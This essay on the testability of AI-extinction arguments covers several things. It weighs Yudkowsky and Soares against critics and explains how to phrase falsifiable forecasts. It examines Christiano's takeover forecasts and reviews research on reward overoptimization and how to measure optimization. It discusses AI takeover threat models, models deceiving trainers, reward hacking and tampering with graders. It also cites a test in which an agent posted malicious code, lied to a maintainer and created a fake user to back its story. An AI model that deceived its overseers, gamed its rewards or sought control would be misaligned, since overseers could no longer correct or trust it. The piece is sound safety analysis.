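Yudkowsky and Soares also expect early tests to mislead for a specific reason. In a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues, they divide AI development into the period before AI can kill us all or resist changes to its goals, and the period after. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second, because a superintelligence that tried to kill us would succeed.

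Barnett and colleagues object that there is no sharp line between AIs that people can switch off and AIs that could take over the world. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off, but it can't take over the world, and they argue that AIs will pass through the same middle range. If people used genetic engineering to make each generation smarter, they would have many chances to notice problems before the enhanced humans could overpower everyone else. Barnett and colleagues say the same is already happening with language models, which became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them, without a grand solution to alignment.

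This is a good objection to the idea of a sudden jump, but the argument about the gap doesn't depend on a jump. If AIs avoid misbehaving while people can still stop them, as Cohen expects, the first serious attempt will come late even if capability grows slowly. S.K. similarly argues that current models would gain nothing by attempting a takeover, because none of them could survive without people. S.K. also thinks leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them.

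The middle range still matters, because an AI that could not conquer the world might be able to steal some money, copy itself to another server or sabotage a rival's training. An AI with the relevant motives but imperfect judgment should sometimes try such things and get caught. A defender who says that even this won't happen has to assume that AIs become good at judging their chances before they become capable of smaller crimes. That is an additional claim about present and near-future systems, which researchers can check.

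The theory's claim about motives is that training produces strange drives, which are visible in unusual situations. Its claim about takeover is that AIs with such drives will kill us once they can. The six observations are supposed to support the claim about motives, so that claim can be tested now. The claim about takeover has no safe early test. Yudkowsky and Soares weaken the connection between the two when they warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, perhaps because a new kind of AI replaces language models or because AIs redesign themselves. They may be right, but then the six observations are also weak evidence about superintelligence.

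S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, to show how gradual improvement might fail. In the story, a company improves its models step by step, and misalignment goes unnoticed because researchers can no longer read the models' reasoning. A story is not evidence that this will happen. But according to S.K., *AI 2027* concedes that misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the outlook better, if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in plain English. This concession is useful because people will be able to check whether those AIs reason that way before any takeover.

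### True claims that nobody could test

Some claims are true even though people in certain positions can't test them. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried all distant galaxies out of sight, and the nearby ones will probably have merged. Astronomers living then would see a single galaxy surrounded by emptiness. An astronomer who proposed that there were billions of others would be right, but no observation could support her claim.

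In a second example, people have spent their whole lives in a sealed bunker. They see things fall but never see two objects attract each other, so Newton's theory that all masses attract would strike them as a needlessly complicated way of saying that things fall. People often call a claim untestable when nobody has yet thought of the test, but the bunker's inhabitants could test this one by measuring the tiny pull of heavy lead balls on a suspended weight, as Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s.

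These examples show that an untestable claim can be true, but they give no reason to believe any particular one, because we picked them knowing that they were true. People in the bunker could also come up with a hundred false theories about the outside world, each as hard to test as Newton's. Someone there who was 95% sure of Newton's theory before doing the experiment would be correct but lucky.

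Kovarik and colleagues give a more specific explanation of why extinction claims might be hard to test. One can't safely try the experiment, and even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI. The alternative is to study a simplified model. They compare this to an argument about whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If Bob says that it will miss because the Moon moves, a diagram with a stationary Moon can't settle the matter, however accurate it is otherwise. By the same reasoning, a model that can evaluate the argument for extinction must meet several conditions:

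- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" must be built out of simpler parts. A model in which the agent has one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" is uninformative.
- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A racing game in which a boat can crash is not enough.
- The agent needs at least one of four ways around restrictions: using other agents that respond flexibly, copying itself, interfering with restrictions that are part of its environment, or exploiting dynamics that its designers did not know about.
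- Whoever built or chose the model must have aimed at a reasonably accurate picture of the thing in question. Chess is a fine model of chess but a poor one of war between medieval kingdoms.

A rigorous proof also requires experts to find nearly optimal strategies in the model and show that they are nearly optimal. Experts can do this for toy problems and some variants of poker, but not for the real world. Each condition on the list makes the model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too hard to solve. Models that are easy to solve tend to be misleadingly safe. In a small grid world, for example, one can make a goal harmless by writing a formula that detects when the "humans" are dead and attaching a huge penalty to their deaths, but nobody knows how to write such a formula for the real world.

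So the shortage of tests may have a cause other than evasiveness. Kovarik and colleagues claim only that current methods might be unable to detect the dynamics, whether or not the risk is real. Their explanation also covers only what happens when an agent pursues a goal to the extreme, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is largely about what goals training produces.

### Whether the denial is any easier to test

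A claim can be refutable even when its denial is not. "All ravens are black" is one example, and "No AI will ever take over" has the same form. Some defenders are therefore mistaken when they argue that if nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial, so untestability can't count against both. The book's title also has this form. It means that every superintelligence kills everyone, so one that left people alive past a set deadline would refute it. The title is therefore falsifiable in the strict sense, but testing it requires building a superintelligence, and if the title is true, nobody would survive to learn the result.

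A better version of the reply drops the strict definition and asks whether two theories make different predictions before some date. If pessimists and optimists both expect models to behave well until it is too late, then good behaviour doesn't favour either theory, and everyone should fall back on what they believed beforehand. Barnett and colleagues fall back on the record of other technologies, which became safer by trial and error, while their opponents fall back on the thought that building something more powerful than humanity, with different goals, is dangerous on its face.

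Theories can still differ in how much a failed prediction would count against them. Suppose an optimist gives a 90% chance that the next generation of models will pass some test of good behaviour, while a pessimist's theory is compatible with either result and gives 50%. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should give the optimist's 64% after a pass and 17% after a failure, so the optimist has more to lose than to gain. A theory compatible with any result slowly loses credibility to a rival whose risky predictions keep coming true. This helps the critics only if they have made such predictions. "Human drives" is hardly a risky prediction, since humans are kind and cruel, honest and deceitful, and almost any behaviour would fit.

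### What the lack of a test counts against

The lack of an early test is not evidence against the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. But it removes one way of becoming confident in the claim, so any confidence has to come from theoretical arguments. One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues finds this acceptable, since many arguments about AI risk are logical ones. In the commenter's view, if a person can work out how a model could deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry about future models that could work it out too. The commenter also complains that when researchers demonstrate such behaviour, critics dismiss the demonstration as artificial. Both points seem fair, but a reason to worry justifies much less confidence than the near-certainty in the book's title. An argument with five independent steps, each 90% likely to be sound, is only 59% likely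 to be sound throughout.

Some of the critics' points count against the claim itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced humans who use birth control. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds little information and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think human learning is the closer analogy, and that people raised to believe lending at interest is immoral reliably come to believe it. If they are right, one of the main reasons for expecting alien preferences is gone, whether or not anyone can test the claim. Another forum commenter replied that developers don't choose the parameters one by one. They choose a fairly simple scoring function and a standard update rule, which would easily fit in a genome. That reply weakens the critics' claim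 about control, but it doesn't make the comparison with evolution sound.

Other points affect only how much we should trust the people involved. If Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their past statements to fit new results, we should give their assurances less weight, but their arguments would be no better or worse. Whether Yudkowsky deserves credit for foreseeing the failures of today's models also affects only how much we should trust him. A forum commenter objected to giving him that credit because researchers had met specification gaming years before he wrote about AI risk. In a 1998 bicycle simulation, for example, the program earned reward for riding toward a goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles. Predicting more of what a field already knows is weak evidence of special insight. Much of the forum discussion was about money. Some commenters pointed to Mechanize's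 business and others to Yudkowsky's $600,000 salary, but neither is evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

People can also become less confident that superintelligence would cause extinction without becoming confident that it is safe. S.K. asks readers to suppose that superintelligence has a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and says that building it would still be a bad idea. Someone could agree with S.K. while accepting every criticism of the book's certainty.

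## Writing the prediction so that it can fail

Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics can't agree on what the theory of alien drives predicted, partly because nobody wrote the prediction down precisely before the results came in. A forecaster can avoid most disputes of this kind by taking five steps in order:

1. Quote the original claim, with its date and any conditions that came with it.
2. Replace each ambiguous word with a definition.
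3. Name the systems, the behaviour, the threshold, the amount of optimization and the deadline.
4. State a probability.
5. Say which outcomes would be a miss, and which would leave the question open.

Take the conclusion of the three-step argument, that enough training yields a system that pursues reward. "Pursues reward" could mean earning a lot of it, tampering with it, or preferring it to what users want. "A system" could mean one system or all of them, and "enough" could mean any amount. A defender might settle these as follows, with numbers invented for the example:

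> By the end of 2028, most language models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of reinforcement learning on tasks where they could edit their own tests will choose a higher score over the user's stated wishes in more than half of 200 test cases written by an outside team. The forecast probability is 70%.

If most of these models choose the score in at most half of the cases, the prediction counts as a miss for the defender. If outsiders manage to test fewer than five such models, there is no result for either side to count.

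The defender sets the probability after the wording because any change to the wording should change the probability. A defender who said 70% and then raises the threshold from half of the cases to 90% should lower that probability. Stating a number also prevents the defender from answering a miss with "I only said it was likely". Forecasts made at 70% should fail three times in ten, so one miss doesn't refute the argument, but it does count against the defender's record.

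### Turner's two predictions

Alex Turner, who argued that training on reward need not produce a system that pursues it, has already taken most of these steps. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he called an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In his example, the agent would rather get the reward without eating a pizza than eat the pizza without the reward. The agent need not represent reward internally, so researchers can apply the definition by watching what the agent chooses.

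In 2025 he predicted that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. A result that meets all the conditions in this table would refute that prediction.

| Condition | What it excludes | How it could make the prediction too safe |
|---|---|---|
| A peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication shows the behaviour | Rumours and anecdotes | Nobody runs the test, or a lab keeps the result private |
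| Given a clear choice, the system takes reward without task completion more than 70% of the time, across diverse contexts | Occasional or local cases | A system that does this 60% of the time doesn't count |
| The behaviour emerged from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so | Systems that someone built to maximize reward | Turner's supporters can call any awkward training run non-standard |
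| The system tries to influence the reward signal itself | Specification gaming, such as hard-coded test answers | A system that puts reward first without tampering doesn't count |

The 70% condition could apply to the average across contexts or to each context separately. A model that chooses reward 95% of the time in seven coding contexts and 20% of the time in three others averages 72.5%, so it passes on the first reading and fails on the second. The number of trials also matters, because a model with a true rate of 65% would score above 70% in a hundred trials about one time in eight.

 

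The tampering condition makes the 2025 prediction narrower than the 2022 definition. Suppose a model reliably gives its grader whatever scores well, leaves the user's task undone, and never touches the grader. By the 2022 definition, this model is a reward optimizer, and it is what a defender of the argument expected, but it would not refute the 2025 prediction. The condition can also be read too broadly. Turner's examples of influencing the signal include deceiving the process that assigns reward, and a model that hard-codes test answers arguably does that. He clearly doesn't intend to count such a model, but two judges could disagree about similar cases. They could avoid most of these disagreements by classifying a dozen borderline cases beforehand.

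Excluding instructions and demonstrations is reasonable, because Turner thinks it would be easy to make a model prioritize reward on purpose. The word "standard" is weak, because developers who catch a model tampering will probably change how they train it, and the new method will then become the standard one.

Each condition also makes it less likely that anyone will prove Turner wrong. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 30% chance that some system shows the pattern of choices, a 60% chance that it then came from standard training, a 50% chance that it also tampers, and an 80% chance that someone publishes the result. The product is about 7%, so this defender would still expect Turner's prediction to hold, despite taking reward optimizers quite seriously. If Turner's own figure were 3%, his being right would barely distinguish the two views, so a scorer should ask both sides for a probability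 under the same criteria.

The prediction is risky in some respects. A single published system is enough to refute it, however many others behave well. If 50 teams looked and each had a 2% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false report would be about 64%, so a lot depends on which reports count as "credible". The criteria also set no upper limit on training, so Turner can't excuse a failed prediction by saying that the system was trained too hard. And they cover more methods than the essay does. A note he added to the essay in September 2023 limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network without learning a model of its environment, whereas the 2025 criteria require only standard reinforcement learning.

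Turner's criteria include no deadline or probability. Without a deadline, neither his success nor a defender's failure is ever final. A public forecasting market that used his criteria would add a closing date and a probability from people on neither side.

Turner's second prediction deals with imitation. Language models have read a great deal about clever AIs that chase reward, and a model that takes itself to be a clever AI might act the part. To defeat the second prediction, a result must defeat the first and also pass at least one further test:

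- Researchers replicate it in a model that never saw text about AI.
- It persists after they remove the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AI, using a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable.
- A credible analysis shows that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning alone.

Turner has named the evidence that would make him stop blaming stories about AI, but that evidence is hard to gather. The first test requires someone to train a capable model on filtered text, the second needs a reliable method, and the third depends on who counts as credible. The prediction could go unrefuted for years because nobody has run the tests. Until someone seriously tries to refute it, its survival should count as no result, though surviving twenty such attempts would be impressive.

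### The dispute over value misspecification

Most older claims came with no scoring criteria, so a scorer has to extract a prediction from the text while already knowing what happened. Matthew Barnett tried this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), two years before he co-wrote the Mechanize essay. He argued that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

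Barnett read the three as having said that two things would be hard: writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about that function. He cited a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task," and a 2017 talk about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4 usually does what people mean and gives sensible answers when asked whether an outcome is good. Barnett concluded that the first problem had turned out easier than the three had said, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

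Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996 thought" that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. On his reading, the complexity of human wishes was supposed to matter because it makes getting them into the AI's preferences, which is the difficult step, more dangerous, not because it makes them hard to predict. GPT-4's good answers about ethics don't show that anyone can get those wishes into an AI's preferences.

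Barnett replied that he had never accused anyone of thinking a superintelligence wouldn't understand people. One commenter then restated the disagreement in a way Barnett accepted. If human values are a small target, an AI is unlikely to end up caring about them by chance. Barnett answers that a short piece of code can now point at the target by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Another commenter objected that a short piece of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment.

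The old texts support both readings. The institute's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, describes writing out human intentions in full as implausible if not impossible. It also says that an AI could learn them, but that working out the intended goals is not enough unless the system is built to pursue them. So Barnett is right that the researchers treated specifying values as a real difficulty, and Yudkowsky is right that they didn't expect solving it to remove the main difficulty. Neither reading includes a date or a threshold, so GPT-4 can't clearly refute either.

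A better candidate dates from 2010, when Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The remark suggests that AI would understand ordinary language only shortly before it became powerful enough to run the world. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language ability as good as GPT-3's or GPT-4's so early. Whether the prediction has failed depends on how much time "modestly" allows. If it means three years, and GPT-4 in 2023 counts as understanding English, the prediction has already failed, but if it means ten years, the prediction is still open. Choosing either number for the result it gives would be using hindsight, so a scorer should report the result for a range of values and bear in mind that the remark was a quip.

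Memory, including the author's own, is a poor guide to what someone predicted. In a later review of Barnett's post, one reader argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's early essays in 2024 knows better what they say than someone who read them in 2008. The recent reader does seem to know the wording better, but also knows about GPT-4 and may find predictions about it that nobody saw at the time. Comments from when the essays first appeared are useful because they show how readers understood a claim before they knew the outcome.

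The scorer should write out each plausible reading as a separate prediction, using only what people knew at the time, and ask both sides which one they accept. If they can't agree, the scorer can score both readings or record that the author made no clear prediction. The scorer shouldn't change the claim or attribute it to someone else. A year after his post, Barnett admitted that he had worded it carelessly. He restated his main point, which was that around 2015 many people on the forum LessWrong expected AIs to follow a flawed goal rigidly and literally, and that language models generally don't. That may well be true, but it is a claim about a community, and the community's mistake wouldn't automatically count against Soares.

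It also helps to ask what future evidence would change someone's mind. In the same discussion, Vojta Kovarik, who later led the paper on extinction and Goodhart's law, said the question had always been whether powerful AIs would robustly care about human preferences. He said he would update his view if developers could, without filtering inputs or outputs, make language models impossible to jailbreak. This test still needs a deadline and a standard for "impossible", but it is much easier to check than anything the others had said.

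### A claim with a deadline

Unlike those older claims, Paul Christiano's recent warning has a deadline. Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

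He also defined the outcome. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would call the shots on Earth, as humans do today, and even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. By this definition, a disastrous cyberattack would not count. The three years end on 9 or 10 November 2029, because Wells puts the lecture on a Monday and Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, puts it on the Tuesday.

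"High" is the vague word. Wells, Dellinger (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, and Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano* report several figures that Christiano has given. These figures cover different periods and depend on different conditions.

| When | Outcome | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of human control | One year | None | 4% |
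| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of human control | Three years | None | 15% |
| Toronto lecture | AI takeover | Three years | Developers build as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Podcast, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Podcast, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
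| Podcast, 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | No slowing | About one in three |

According to Dellinger, Christiano doesn't think companies like OpenAI will build as fast as they can. If Christiano is right, nobody will ever score the coin flip. A scorer would have to define "as fast as possible" now, or else anyone could explain three uneventful years by saying that developers had slowed down.

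The podcast figure is imprecise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, rounds it to 10%, but 4% is also more like 10% than 1% by ratio, since 10 is 2.5 times 4 and 4 is four times 1. The board member's phrase is therefore compatible with his September forecast. He has probably become more worried since then, as he called recent progress extremely alarming, but a scorer should ask him for a number.

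Retellings make this worse. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, attributes to Christiano a 20% chance that within a year AI will leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Dellinger attributes that statement to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris's forecast also includes collateral damage such as major wars, which Christiano's definition leaves out. Wilkins also shortens the coin flip's period from three years to "the next year or so". Anyone who used this article to score Christiano would therefore be judging him on Shlegeris's forecast and on a deadline Christiano did not give.

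Christiano's claim also needs signs that people could check before 2029. He said the field has already seen roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad, and Constantin reports that hundreds of mathematical results produced by OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month influenced Christiano. These results are strong evidence that AI is advancing quickly but weaker evidence of a coming takeover, because someone who expects powerful AI to stay under control could have predicted them too. A list of warning signs is also more convincing if its author wrote it before the signs appeared.

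His account of how a takeover could happen suggests better tests. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that AI development is becoming more automated, which could rapidly increase the labour going into AI research. If this leads quickly to superintelligence, he thinks people will quite likely lose control at some point in the process. By November 2027 we'll know whether superintelligence has arrived, but its absence would be only mild evidence against him, since he gave about two chances in three that it wouldn't arrive by then, even without any slowing. If it did arrive and people could still reliably correct it and switch it off a year later, that would be strong evidence against his claim about losing control.

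Evidence about control could come sooner. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code, lied to the software's maintainer, and created a second agent that posed as a user to support its story. One incident doesn't establish a trend, but he could forecast that, on a fixed set of tests, models released in late 2027 will deceive their overseers more often than models released in late 2026. If the rate fell, he might say that better models hide their deception better, but he would have to say so in advance and explain how to test that explanation.

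Two other forecasters have made nearer-term predictions. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, puts it at about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that AIs that year will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His forecast about games is bold, because one unbeaten game would refute it and some games have no ending to reach. Both men's expectations for 2027 could be shown wrong within thirteen months, but neither forecast would tell us whether people can control such systems.

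Christiano's September figures, a 4% risk in the first year and 15% over three years, also imply a risk of about 11% over the last two years if nothing happens in the first. If he then forecasts 15% over the next three years, the old forecast should still stay on the record until September 2029.

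## Measuring how strongly a system has been optimized

Christiano's forecasts can be checked on a set date, but the forecast that enough training yields a system that pursues reward can be checked only after some amount of optimization, so checking it requires a way to measure that amount. Researchers have at least five measures: the number of training steps, the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, how many attempts a developer samples before keeping the best one, and how far the score falls short of the maximum. A system can be near the limit by one measure and far from it by another, so "not yet near the limit" means very little unless the speaker specifies the measure.

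### Training steps and computing power

A training step is one update to the network. Steps are easy to count, but how much they achieve depends on what the model learned beforehand. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit a flawed grader during reinforcement learning. The experimenters also trained some models on example solutions before reinforcement learning, and some of those solutions contained exploits. These models started reinforcement learning with an exploit rate near zero but learned to exploit the grader within 100 steps, and in two of them the rate peaked at 80–90%.

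*SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of a model's sampled outputs exploit the grader. A model that exploits the grader more often at the start doesn't necessarily reach onset sooner, and the same starting model can reach it at very different steps under different training recipes. Because repeated runs of the same recipe also differ by chance, the paper aims to forecast a probability distribution over onset steps before the run begins. Such a forecast is a threshold premise with its uncertainty included, and a defender of an optimization-limit argument could make the same kind of forecast.

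Computing power allows for the fact that some steps cost more than others. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on finding out how a model's success rate on held-out maths problems depends on computing power C. They fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B = 1, the model has made 90% of its gain at 9 times C_mid and 99% at 99 times C_mid. In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run, and the extrapolated curve closely matched the next 50,000.

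Their ceilings differ between recipes. One change, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. But even unlimited training with that recipe would leave the model failing 39% of the problems, so the limit of training is far from the optimal policy. A model at 0.60 would be almost at the limit but far from optimal, so a critic could truthfully cite the first fact and a defender the second. The three-step argument needs the optimum, so plateaus like this one weaken it, though developers can move the ceiling by changing the recipe.

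It is also hard to tell from early data whether there is a ceiling at all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with one that has no ceiling and rises with the logarithm of computing power. Both fit the data almost perfectly, because the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. In maths, extrapolations were very reliable up to about twice the computing power, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. That is more than three doublings, so we can't learn much about the next generation from a method that works for one.

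### Shortfall from the best possible score

If we know the highest possible score, we can measure how far a system falls short of it. But a system can be extremely close to the maximum without doing what the optimal policy does, as in the example where tampering earns 100.01 points. The shortfall is more informative when we also know the best score that honest work can earn.

Suppose a programming test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on five of them. An honest programmer who solves everything correctly scores 95. A model that scores 99 must have matched at least four of the wrong answers, which is strong evidence of specification gaming. We can infer almost nothing from a score of 90, because the model may have solved 90 questions honestly or hard-coded all 90. If the key has no errors, even a perfect score could come from honest work. When the grader is a neural network, usually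 nobody knows the highest score it can give.

### Divergence and best-of-n selection

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. For each output, we divide the probability that the trained model gives it by the probability that the starting model gave it, then take the natural logarithm. The KL is the average of this logarithm over the trained model's outputs, measured in nats. If the trained model produces each of its outputs 7.4 times as often as the starting model did, the KL is about 2 nats.

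We can calculate it exactly for best-of-n selection, where a developer keeps the top-scoring of n answers. Rank all possible answers by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, while the best of n samples has density nu^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The KL is the average of log(nu^(n−1)) under that density. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n, so:

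KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats.

| Samples, n | KL in nats | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Researchers often use the square root of the divergence as their measure of distance, because the possible improvement grows with it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method of selection with divergence K can raise the average quality by more than σ√(2K). For picking the best of 1,000 answers, this bound is 3.4σ, close to the gain of about 3.2σ that a perfect judge would achieve.

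### The 2022 study of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this distance to study what happens when a developer optimizes too hard against an imperfect grader. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimize a language model against it. Checking the results against real human preferences is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

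One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was a sponge, which the gold model also liked. The best of 100 was about a tornado. The proxy scored this answer far higher than the sponge, and the gold model scored it below average. Results for a single prompt are erratic (at n = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, which the gold model liked even better than the sponge), but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score was:

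- for best-of-n selection, d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where the gold score is α²/(4β), and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

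Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values. Under best-of-n, the gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and falls back to its starting value at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion. A developer using this proxy could easily draw enough samples to pass the peak, but never enough to see the whole decline.

Gao and colleagues attribute much of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it will keep rewarding length even when answers are absurdly long. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the same explanation. The decline is an example of specification gaming, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the language models were pursuing reward.

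The study also tested a prediction. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still worked. This is a stronger test than most optimization-limit arguments have passed, although it extended d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n selection, both to reach the peak and to pass it. A model can move a long way from its starting point by changing its style in ways that don't affect the score, while a small, well-aimed change can make a large difference. The two methods looked more alike when the proxy's score was used as the measure instead, but that score was harder to predict. They also say that their formulas may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the grader,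 which is the behaviour Cohen's argument is about.

### What later studies confirmed and changed

The rise and fall has held up well, but the exact formula is not settled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well. The choice of formula matters for predictions beyond the range of the data. If both curves peak at the same distance, then at twice that distance the quadratic has lost the entire gain, while the logarithmic curve keeps 61% of it.

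*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the average true reward in best-of-n selection has at most one turning point as n increases. If those conditions hold and the average has risen and then begun to fall, it won't rise again at larger n. But if it falls from the start, the theorem allows it to rise later.

KL has proved less reliable across models than the 2022 results suggested. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for language models of two sizes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies three sizes of the Pythia model, trained with a method that encourages varied outputs. The smallest and largest drifted steadily from their starting points without immediate collapse, while the middle one overoptimized severely at similar KL values. So a KL threshold taken from one model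 may be wrong for another size of the same model.

The quality of the proxy grader also matters. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and best-of-n selection up to n = 8,192, and varied the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. Their theory implies that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so once K exceeds about log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks making things worse. In their main experiment, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for M itself. (Plain log M explained 99.0%, so this experiment hardly favors the square root over the plain logarithm, though the results with larger proxies do.) By this rule, the useful K is limited to about 6.4 nats for a proxy trained on 600 comparisons and 12.6 for one trained on 300,000. A threshold of 8 nats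 would therefore be above the limit for the first proxy and well below it for the second.

The effect of optimization also depends on the starting point. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. When half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, the share of correct answers fell throughout training while the share of accepted answers rose. When 30% were wrong, the share of correct answers began to fall only later in training. When 10% were wrong, both shares kept rising through the end of the recorded training.

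### Sudden shifts and measures chosen afterwards

These curves are smooth, so they give some warning. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found reward hacking in five of nine settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly, with almost no warning, as the network controlling the agent grew.

In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slightly slowed the other cars. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road, which let the motorway traffic move faster but kept the stopped car from making progress. Someone who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have expected better merging. Pan and colleagues also tried three automatic detectors that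 compared each agent with a trusted one. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

The shifts may be less sudden than they look, because the networks differed in size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand, and intermediate sizes might have shown a more gradual change. Still, the shifts give some support to the "not yet" reply. But a defender who relies on them can no longer treat a gentle upward trend as evidence that the trend will continue.

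Pan and colleagues used four measures of optimization: network size, training steps, the precision of the agent's actions, and the quality of its observations. The score did not always rise with these measures. When they gave the agent finer control over the cars, its score stayed roughly the same while the true reward fell. Measuring optimization by the score would not have shown this increase in optimization.

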